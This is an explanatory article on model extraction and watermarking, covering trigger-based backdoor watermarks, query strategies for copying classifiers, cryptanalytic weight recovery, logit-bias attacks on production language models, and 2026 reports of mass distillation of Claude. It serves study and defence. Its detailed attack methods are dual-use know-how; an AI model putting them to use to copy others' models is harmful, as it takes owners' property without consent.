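# Model extraction attacks and why watermarks unrelated to the task do not survive them

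## What are model extraction and model watermarking?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by querying it. Someone who does not have the model sends it inputs, records its answers, and uses the pairs to build another model that behaves in much the same way. Model watermarking is a way for the owner to recognise such copies. The owner trains a secret behaviour into the original and later checks suspect models for it. Researchers first developed both ideas on classifiers, which sort inputs such as pictures or sound clips into a fixed list of classes. Both now matter for language models too.

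People usually copy a model because making one is expensive. A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Finding good weights takes many examples labeled with the right answers, a lot of computing time, and trial and error over the network's design. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cite a Google model with 340 million weights that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware for each training run, and note that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. They also describe attackers who care little about the money and want a copy they can inspect, so that they can prepare inputs that will fool the original or find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

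### What a deployed model gives away

Owners commonly keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes an arrangement in which a customer pays for each query and gets an output back, but sees neither the weights nor the architecture (the number and kind of layers in the network). Researchers call this black-box access. The model under attack is the victim model, and the model the attacker produces is the copy, also called the surrogate, substitute or student.

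How much an answer reveals depends on the service. A classifier first computes a raw number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a photograph of a cat, the scores might be 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck". The service can return all of these confidence scores, only the highest few, the top class with its score, or the top class alone, which is a hard label. Some services might also expose the logits. Jagielski and colleagues order attackers by this kind of access and expect more detailed output to make an attack more effective. A language model also computes scores, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next, but the customer normally receives only the finished text.

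The attacker usually knows something else about the victim model. Someone copying a classifier of skin diseases, for example, knows what it is for and can probably collect unlabelled pictures of skin. The victim may also be derived from a public model that the attacker can download. The victim's weights stay hidden, as does its behaviour on inputs that nobody has thought of sending.

### What counts as a good copy

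A copy can resemble its victim in more than one sense. Write $f(x)$ for the victim's answer to an input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the copy's answer and $y$ for the correct one. Let $D$ be the task distribution, the kind of inputs the model is meant to handle, with their natural frequencies. Jagielski and colleagues separate three aims:

- accuracy, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[\hat f(x)=y]$, is how often the copy is right;
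- fidelity, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)=f(x)]$, is how often the copy agrees with the victim;
- functional equivalence requires $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input $x$.

Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 answers, including the mistakes, has 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy. A copy that classifies every photograph correctly has 90 percent fidelity and 100 percent accuracy. Someone who wants a free classifier would prefer the more accurate copy, while someone looking for the victim's weak spots needs the more faithful one. An attacker may also measure fidelity on another distribution, such as photographs with small deliberate distortions.

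Functional equivalence is much stricter than high fidelity because it requires the copy to match its victim on every possible input, including abstract paintings, television static and any other arrangement of pixels. A copy could match its victim on every photograph a customer will ever send and still differ on static. Inputs like these, which do not come from the task distribution, are called out-of-distribution, and many owners have used them for their watermarks.

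Even a functionally equivalent copy may have different weights from the victim's. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged, so queries can't distinguish the two versions.

### Distillation, with and without permission

The standard technique for training one model on another's outputs is distillation, which Jagielski and colleagues credit to Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers. Developers ordinarily use it to compress a large network, the teacher, that is accurate but slow and costly to run. They train a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs, then deploy the student. Companies can do this with their own models, and a distilled version of OpenAI's early GPT language model was already in circulation in 2019.

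Confidence scores make good teaching material because they say more than a label does. The 0.09 for "dog" tells the student that this particular cat looks somewhat like a dog, and a hard label would have thrown that away. During training, the student's weights move so as to reduce the cross-entropy between the teacher's scores $t_k$ and its own scores $s_k$:

$$H(t,s) = -\sum_k t_k \log s_k$$

With a hard label, one $t_k$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one term of the sum remains, whereas with full scores every class contributes. Developers often soften the teacher's scores first by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T=2$, the scores 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives the less likely classes more influence on training.

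Distillation is a form of model extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. The student goes through the same kind of training, but it need not be smaller than the teacher, and its maker has to work with whatever the owner's service returns.

### Secret inputs as a watermark

Watermarking was applied to photographs, film and music before neural networks. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that all these media contain some redundancy. For example, the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness can carry a hidden message because no viewer will notice the change. A neural network has redundancy in its weights. It usually has many more weights than its task requires, so many different settings of them work about equally well, and the owner can choose one that also carries a secret. Some schemes write the secret into the weights,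 so only someone who can inspect the suspect model's weights can read it. Others write it into the model's answers to chosen inputs, so anyone who can query the model can check for it.

An owner can normally check a rival's online service only by sending it queries. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built such a check from a known security flaw, the backdoor. A backdoored network works normally except on a few inputs known to whoever planted the backdoor, where it gives wrong answers arranged in advance. When the backdoor is used as a watermark, these inputs are called trigger inputs. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They then trained a network on the ordinary photographs and the triggers together, with two trigger images in every batch.

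Because the labels are random, the network can't learn a rule for them and has to memorise each trigger separately. Someone who discovers a few triggers therefore learns nothing about the rest. The table gives the results of Adi and colleagues on three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, CIFAR-100, with 100, and the much larger ImageNet, with about 1,000.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, unmarked / marked | Arranged answers on triggers, unmarked / marked |
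|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% / 93.81% | 7% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% / 73.67% | 1% / 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% / 66.51% | 0% / 100% |

The marked networks learned every trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs moved by less than 0.4 percentage points, once upwards.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar scheme in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, with three ways of making triggers. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, calls the three Content, Noise and Unrelated. A trigger can be an ordinary picture with a pattern added or a picture unrelated to the task. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of an added pattern, in which a handwritten digit gets a white square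 of three by three pixels in the corner and a changed label. Here the network does learn a rule, which is that the square overrides the digit. On two image datasets, Zhang and colleagues recognised all their marked models, and marking did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

Whether a network learns the watermark depends on the training method as well as on spare capacity. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested the scheme of Adi and colleagues on a lightweight classifier that represents each class by one very long list of numbers. With two training methods that adjust the lists after each mistake, the classifier learned nearly all of 50 triggers and lost at most 0.58 percentage points of accuracy. With a cruder method that only adds up the examples of each class, it got only 3 to 8 right, about what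 chance would give, although the lists were just as long. On one dataset, the cruder method failed the stricter version of the ownership test even when the team added half as many trigger examples as there were ordinary ones.

Adi and colleagues designed their watermark to detect theft by customers who buy a trained model and resell it. Such a customer has the weights and may try to remove the watermark by training the model further. The watermark survived this fairly well. After the researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 network on a different set of photographs, it still gave the arranged answer on 72 percent of the triggers. Someone who copies a model through queries instead trains a new model on the victim's answers, without using the watermarked weights, and the copy usually lacks the watermark.

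### How many matches are enough?

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger inputs and counts how many of the prearranged answers it returns. A few will match by chance, so the owner has to know how many matches could be due to chance. Poursiami and colleagues give the calculation, which does not depend on the type of classifier.

Let there be $K$ triggers and $C$ classes, and assume that the suspect model has no connection with the secret triggers. The owner drew each label at random, so each trigger matches with probability $1/C$. This holds however lopsided the model's habits are. A model that calls every strange image a frog will still match about one trigger in ten when there are ten classes, because about one in ten triggers carries the label "frog". The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting $M$ or more by luck is

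$$p = \sum_{j=M}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{K-j}$$

With 50 triggers and 10 classes, an unrelated model matches 5 on average. It matches at least 10 by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. An owner who wants $p$ below 0.01 needs 11 matches, which give 0.00935. For $p$ below 0.001, the owner needs 14, which give 0.00029, because 13 give a value just above 0.001. If a marked network returns all 50 arranged answers, $p$ is $10^{-50}$.

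The owner needs fewer matches when there are more classes, because a chance match is less likely. With 26 classes, 7 matches meet the looser standard and 8 meet the stricter one. With six classes, the owner needs 16 and 18.

Poursiami and colleagues also checked the formula against real models, running 36,000 tests per dataset on models that had no mark or a mark made with a different key. On a set of handwritten digits, 0.925 percent of the tests reached 11 matches, compared with the predicted 0.935 percent. The formula predicts 14 or more matches in 0.029 percent of tests. The measured rates were 0.014 percent on the digits and 0.042 percent on a set of clothing pictures, but these represent only about 5 and 15 tests, where the formula predicts about 10.

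Many papers report a watermark success rate, which is the share of trigger inputs on which a model gives the arranged answer. Some first subtract the rate for unmarked models. A model that passes the test with 11 matches out of 50 has a success rate of only 22 percent before any subtraction, so a mark can fade a great deal in a copy and still pass.

The calculation assumes that the owner chose the triggers before seeing the suspect model's answers. Otherwise anyone could send 50 unusual images to a stranger's model, record its answers, and present the list as a watermark with a perfect score. Adi and colleagues, and later Poursiami and colleagues, prevent this with a cryptographic commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a short, dated code computed from the triggers and their labels. The code does not reveal the triggers, but it prevents the owner from swapping in others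 later. A low $p$ then rules out both luck and a list made up afterwards, but it may not prove copying.

Random labels make the threshold easy to compute, but some watermarks don't use them. Some schemes use adversarial examples as triggers, which are inputs altered slightly so that the owner's model misclassifies them. An unrelated model may misclassify the same inputs, at a rate nobody can calculate in advance. Lukas and colleagues found that many papers gave no method for setting the threshold. They set it by training many unmarked models and measuring how often those produce the arranged answers, which they concede limits the method's use in practice.

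## How can a model be copied through its answers alone?

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

School algebra is enough to copy the simplest classifiers. A logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, multiplies each of the input's $d$ numbers (its features) by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

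Here $x$ is the input, $w$ the list of weights and $\beta$ the bias. If the service returns $p$ as a confidence score, the attacker can undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the left-hand side, so each answer gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that $d+1$ queries are therefore enough to find all the unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others.

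An attacker can recover a model with two features, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5 from three queries. The query (0, 0) returns 0.622. Both features are zero, so the weights don't affect the output, and ln(0.622/0.378), about 0.5, is the bias. The query (1, 0) returns 0.924, which the same formula converts to about 2.5. Subtracting the bias gives 2, the first weight. The query (0, 1) returns 0.378, which converts to about −0.5, and subtracting the bias gives −1, the second weight. With outputs rounded to three decimals, the attacker gets a bias of 0.498 and weights of 2.000 and −0.996. More decimals would shrink the error.

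In tests on logistic models that the team had trained on public data, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the attack would have cost under ten cents.

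With more than two classes, or with a small neural network, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker then searches for weights that reproduce the recorded answers, adjusting them step by step as in ordinary training. For logistic models with several classes, one query per unknown was enough for a perfect match. Networks with a layer of 20 hidden units were harder to copy exactly, because the search can settle on the wrong weights even when they fit the recorded answers. For one such network, with 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the victim on 98.2 percent of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96 percent.

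Decision trees need a different method because they have no smooth formula to solve. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which has a fixed label and confidence score. The score identifies the leaf. Suppose an input with size 50 and colour red returns a score of 0.83. The attacker changes the size to 0 and then to 100, gets other scores, and searches in between to find that 0.83 holds for sizes from 40 to 60. The attacker maps the whole tree by repeating this for every feature and every newly found leaf.

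Tramèr and colleagues tried both methods on commercial services, attacking only models that they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML, where customers could charge others to use their decision trees, the team copied a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves exactly. This took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for answers. On Amazon, copying a logistic model for handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Copying a model of personal income took more, 1,485 queries and 15 cents, because the team first had to work out how Amazon sorted numeric features into bins. The Amazon copies matched the originals on every tested input.

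All of this relies on confidence scores. A hard label gives only an inequality, since it shows whether $w\cdot x+\beta$ is above or below zero. An older method by Lowd and Meek recovers equations by moving along a line to the point where the label flips, where $w\cdot x+\beta$ is zero. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack with scores.

Equation solving also requires the attacker to know or guess the type of model. This is realistic for a service that offers only a few model types, but much less so for a large image classifier. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the approach on such classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*, and the copies did no better than chance.

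### Training a copy on the victim's answers

In most attacks on larger models, the attacker simply trains a network on the victim's answers, as in ordinary distillation. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counted 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them for image classifiers. The methods differ mostly in which inputs the attacker chooses.

The choice of inputs matters because an attacker cannot query every possible one. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take $256^{784}$ forms. Random noise is the easiest input to produce, but when Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the copies failed to learn. The researchers suspected that noise is too unlike the inputs the victim model is meant to handle.

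Their solution was to start from a few real examples and alter them. The attacker trains a rough copy on, say, 100 labelled images, and then makes a new image $x'$ from each old image $x$:

$$x' = x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x \hat f_c(x)\right)$$

Here $c$ is the class the victim gave to $x$, and $\hat f_c$ is the copy's score for that class. The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows, for each pixel, whether more brightness would raise or lower the score. The attacker changes each pixel by a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the score, sends the altered images to the victim for labels, adds them to the collection, trains the copy again and repeats. Every round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The method is usually called Jacobian augmentation, after the Jacobian, the matrix of all such gradients.

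Papernot and colleagues tested this attack on MetaMind, a service that trained image classifiers on customers' data and returned only the predicted class for each image. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and MetaMind trained a classifier with 94.97 percent accuracy. A copy started from 150 MNIST images that the classifier had not seen reached 81.20 percent accuracy, and one started from 100 digits that the team drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00 percent.

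These copies read digits poorly, but the team wanted them for making adversarial examples. The MetaMind classifier misread 84.24 percent of the examples made with the better copy and 78.72 percent of those made with the worse one. In a second test, on traffic signs, a copy with 60 percent accuracy was about as useful for this purpose as copies with 71 percent. The method is now a weak way to obtain a free classifier. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets, and *D-ADD* (2025) notes that other attacks give much more accurate copies.

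Orekondy and colleagues instead sent large numbers of real photographs unrelated to the task. Their attacker doesn't know the training data, the architecture or even what the classes mean. Given a photograph of a sofa, a bird classifier must still spread its confidence over its bird classes, and the spread depends on the shapes and textures in the picture. A network trained on enough such answers also works on birds, even if its architecture differs from the victim's. The team made what they called a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

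*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which retested the attack, notes that it relies on getting a full set of confidence scores for every query and on starting the copy from a public network already trained on other images. With 100,000 unrelated pictures and a victim of 94.6 percent accuracy, a copy reached 88.2 percent when trained on the scores but only 53.6 percent when trained on just the top label. Many real services return only the top label, according to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025). Later attacks have closed part of the gap. One that used only labels and 30,000 unrelated pictures reached 83 percent against a victim of about 92 percent.

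An attacker with a large pool of pictures can also choose which ones to send. In active learning, a method borrowed from data labelling, the attacker trains a first copy on a random sample, finds the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, and sends those as the next batch of queries. Using this method on two-class logistic models that returned only hard labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of just 827 queries to reach 99 percent agreement. For small neural networks, they found little benefit over random inputs at the query budgets they tested. Random inputs already reached 99.2 percent agreement on test data for those networks, but took 108,200 queries per model.

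Data-free attacks need no pictures. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce inputs, such as ones on which the copy and the victim disagree. The copy learns from the victim's answers to these inputs, and the generator then has to find new disagreements. This takes an enormous number of queries, typically 8 to 30 million in published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the victim returns confidence scores, many of the copies come within about seven percentage points of the victim's accuracy, which is about 95 percent. When it returns only hard labels, the better copies reach 84.5 and 87.9 percent accuracy, with 8 million queries each.

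The same approach works outside image classification. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items by their features and their links to other items. They tested every attack at the same five query budgets, the smallest a twentieth of the largest. For one widely used family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half the largest budget and then levelled off. Small budgets gave erratic results. On a network of computer products that customers had bought together, average fidelity at the smallest budget ranged from 35.5 to 72.9 percent depending on the attack, and results for the same attack varied widely between runs. Networks in which linked items tend to belong to different classes were consistently harder to copy.

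### What makes a retrained copy better or worse?

Results like these are hard to compare because each attack uses a different victim, data and budget. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) varied the conditions one at a time in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in 180 ways, always with hard labels. One victim was SimpleNet, a small network with 91.76 percent accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34, a common design with about four times as many weights. They trained one from scratch (93.61 percent) and started the other from weights already trained on ImageNet (97.14 percent).

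The attacker's data made a large difference. The table shows the fidelity of copies of the ResNet-34 that was trained from scratch. Each copy is a ResNet-18, a smaller model in the same family, and starts from ImageNet weights.

| Pictures sent to the victim | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the victim's own training data | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
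| CINIC-10, other photographs for the same ten classes | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

An attacker who can find photographs of the right kind of object can therefore make a largely successful copy without the victim's training data. Such photographs are usually easy to find for everyday objects, yet Oliynyk and colleagues found that earlier papers had studied this case less than any other. The generated pictures produced worse copies because they were too simple. Those copies scored well above 90 percent on held-out generated pictures but far lower on real photographs, so an attacker who tests a copy only on generated pictures will greatly overestimate its accuracy.

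Active learning improved the last row, raising fidelity from 73.40 to 78.55 percent at 10,000 queries. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes made the copy worse, perhaps because the first rough copy was too inaccurate to help choose which pictures to send. Oliynyk and colleagues describe this as a data-free attack that needs thousands of queries instead of millions. It does need far fewer queries, but it generates pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public model that can already draw cats and trucks on request, so the attacker needs to know the class names. Older data-free attacks start without that knowledge, and the two best label-only ones still produce copies that are 6 to 9.5 percentage points more accurate.

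Knowing the victim's architecture mattered less than many earlier papers had assumed. When queries were few, a ResNet-18 copy of a ResNet-34 victim often beat a ResNet-34 copy, but the ResNet-34 copy did better once it had 45,000 training examples. The paper concludes that an attacker should choose the size of the copy to suit the amount of data, not to match the victim. Whether the victim had been pretrained also made a difference. A SimpleNet copy trained from scratch on 45,000 generated pictures agreed with a ResNet-34 victim on 68 percent of test photographs when the victim had also been trained from scratch, but on only 51 percent when the victim had been pretrained.

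Copies reproduce the victim's correct answers far more often than its mistakes, and this is the finding that bears most on watermarks. Copies with the same architecture and the victim's own training pictures repeated its answer 95 to 98 percent of the time when it was right, but only 21 to 51 percent of the time when it was wrong. A more accurate victim makes fewer mistakes, so it is easier to copy faithfully. Oliynyk and colleagues call the victim's accuracy a limit on fidelity, but it looks more like a strong tendency, because in their own results a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet agreed with it on 91.95 percent of the test pictures, slightly more than the 91.76 percent that SimpleNet classified correctly.

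Part of the reason may be the pictures the attacker sends. A network makes few mistakes on the photographs it was trained on, so an attacker who sends those gets few mistakes to learn from. Shares calculated from the published figures fit this explanation. ResNet-18 copies of the scratch-trained ResNet-34 repeat about 30 percent of the victim's mistakes when trained on CIFAR-10 and about 43 percent when trained on the outside photographs. For SimpleNet the shares are 23 and 43 percent, while for the pretrained victim they are nearly equal.

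A copy can be more accurate than its victim. The ResNet-34 copy of the scratch-trained ResNet-34 reached 96.67 percent accuracy, three percentage points more than the original, partly because it started from ImageNet weights. It learned the task from the victim's answers, but many of the victim's peculiarities did not carry over.

Confidence scores would have helped these attackers, as they did in every earlier paper that compared the two kinds of answer. Jagielski and colleagues used scores and a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures, and got 91.4 percent fidelity from 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries. The best comparable figure from Oliynyk and colleagues is 84.2 percent, though their victim model was slightly less accurate.

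### Recovering the weights of a neural network

Retraining aims at agreement on the task distribution. A separate line of research tries to compute the victim's actual weights and so to obtain a functionally equivalent copy. It concentrates on networks built from ReLU units, a very common type. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

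$$h(x)=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$$

The unit switches between off and on at the surface $w\cdot x+b=0$. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function, so its output has a constant slope. A kink in the output shows that the attacker's input has crossed some unit's switching surface.

Suppose one unit contributes $3\max(0,\,x_1-2x_2+1)$ to the output. The attacker moves along the line $x_2=0$ and measures the slope from pairs of nearby queries. The attacker finds the kink at $x_1=-1$ by repeatedly halving the interval in which the slope changes. Small steps in each input direction on both sides of the kink then show that the slope jumps by 3 in the first direction and by −6 in the second. These jumps are three times the unit's weights, (1, −2), and the position of the kink gives the bias of 1. The factor of 3 doesn't matter because the next layer can absorb it.

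One question stays open, namely which side of the kink is the "on" side. For any number $z$,

$$\max(0,z)=z+\max(0,-z)$$

so a unit facing one way makes the same kink as a unit facing the other way, apart from a straight slope that the rest of the network could equally well supply. The attacker knows the unit's weights only up to a plus or minus sign. For a layer of 64 units, that leaves $2^{64}$ combinations.

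Jagielski and colleagues used kinks to recover networks with a single hidden layer. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to deeper networks, recovering one layer at a time, but they had to guess the signs, which takes exponential time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and co-workers found the signs in polynomial time, so the work no longer grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2026, other groups extended the attacks to deeper layers and to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. All these attacks need the network's raw output.

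With hard labels, the attacker cannot see slopes but can still find the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie and the label flips. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it meets a unit's switching surface. The attacker searches for label flips to find points on the boundary, follows it to a bend, and measures the direction of the flat piece on each side. After collecting many bends, the attacker groups them by the unit that caused them, computes each unit's weights up to sign, determines the signs, and moves on to the next layer.

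*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that can in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy from labels alone. The attack extracted a network with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core, but its running time is exponential. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) soon removed the exponential step and reported extracting nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers.

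The experiments behind that figure read certain quantities directly from inside the victim, such as the exact direction of the boundary, which an outsider would have to estimate through queries. They also left out the running time for sorting the bends, and according to the same paper, a straightforward version of this step would take weeks. So the experiments tested the mathematics on a sizeable network, but they did not show that a customer of a service could carry out the attack.

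Two papers from 2026 assume access much closer to a customer's. Chen and colleagues replaced the slow sorting step, cutting the time for 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Using only labels, they then attacked a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, trained on handwritten digits. They recovered the first two layers and 26 units of the third, but none of the signs. The second layer alone took about 1.8 billion queries. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, to within about $10^{-11}$ per weight, in under 13 hours and with roughly 2.1 billion queries.

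*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers the signs with fewer queries than the older method. The older method starts at a bend and walks along the boundary in both directions until it hits another bend caused by a later layer. This usually happens sooner on the "on" side, but the attacker has to repeat the walk from 100 to 1,000 different bends, and each walk takes many queries. Ito and colleagues instead use the bends the attacker has already found. The unit's weights affect the direction of the boundary only on the "on" side, so across many bends the angle between the boundary and those weights varies more on that side. About 50 bends are enough to see the difference, with no further queries. In a network with layers of 128 units, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also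 infers the signs from the directions of the boundary, and reports recovering all of them in polynomial time.

With the signs settled, Ito and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first complete attack on trained networks of this kind using only hard labels. The victims had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The copies gave the victim's label on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise, not digits or clothes, so the figure measures agreement far outside the task distribution, where trigger inputs often lie and a retrained copy has no particular reason to match the victim.

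The attack is still far from practical against the models that companies sell. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any list of numbers as an input, and that the network computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, doesn't allow such arbitrary inputs. The queries would also be expensive. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the 2.1 billion needed for LeNet-5 would cost about 210,000 dollars, far more than training such a network. However, as of 2024, hard labels no longer rule out exact recovery in principle.

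### Copying language models

Modern language models are much too large for this kind of recovery, but linear algebra gives access to their last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from the way such a model scores the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first condenses the text so far into a list $h$ of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary:

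$$z=Wh$$

The list of logits is much longer than $h$, so most of its entries can be computed from the others. For example, if the vocabulary has four tokens and $h=(a,b)$, the logits might be $(a,\;b,\;a+b,\;2a-b)$. A list of logits that starts with 3, 2 must then continue with 5, 4. An attacker who collects many such lists and counts how many are linearly independent finds two, the length of $h$. In a real model, this number is the hidden dimension, a basic measure of size that companies often keep secret.

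The same data yield $W$ itself, with one ambiguity. If $G$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the attacker can't tell $W$ from $WG$. This is the counterpart of the unknown scale of a ReLU unit.

No service returned complete logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token. The team raised one token after another into the visible top few, read its value and subtracted the bias. For under 20 dollars, they recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack doesn't produce a working copy, because it leaves all the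 other layers unknown.

An attacker can copy a language model by training on the text it produces. Each token of an answer acts as a hard label for the text before it, so an answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 training examples. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), copying models that classified sentences or answered questions about a passage. Random sequences of words worked as queries, even though noise had failed for Papernot and colleagues. Both the victim and the copy started from public language models, which probably explains much of the difference.

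Copying a general chatbot proved harder at first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies impressed human raters, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. The researchers argued that starting with a stronger model would help more than training on extra answers.

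By 2025, attackers had stronger starting models and richer answers to learn from. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and a student can learn from this reasoning trace as well as the final answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on traces from a Google Gemini model for 1,000 carefully chosen questions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition, the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the team also made the model think for longer. The Gemini model scored 60.0 percent. The choice of questions also mattered, since training on 1,000 random questions gave 36.7 percent, while the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3 percent. Small differences between these scores mean little, because one more correct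 answer adds 3.3 points.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same technique on its own reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reported training smaller open models on 800,000 examples prepared with the large one. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on the same competition, against 79.8 percent for the teacher. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error instead of a teacher's answers, and it scored only 47.0 percent. At that size, learning from a stronger model's written reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

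## How much copying of deployed systems has been observed?

In 2026, the companies that sell access to the leading language models published figures on how often rivals had collected the models' answers for training. Such copying was already suspected in 2024, when security researchers at Microsoft saw people with apparent links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

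### What the companies and the US government reported

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (queries with their answers) with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers that run large pools of accounts.

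A second disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It covers seven Chinese labs and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
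| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | |

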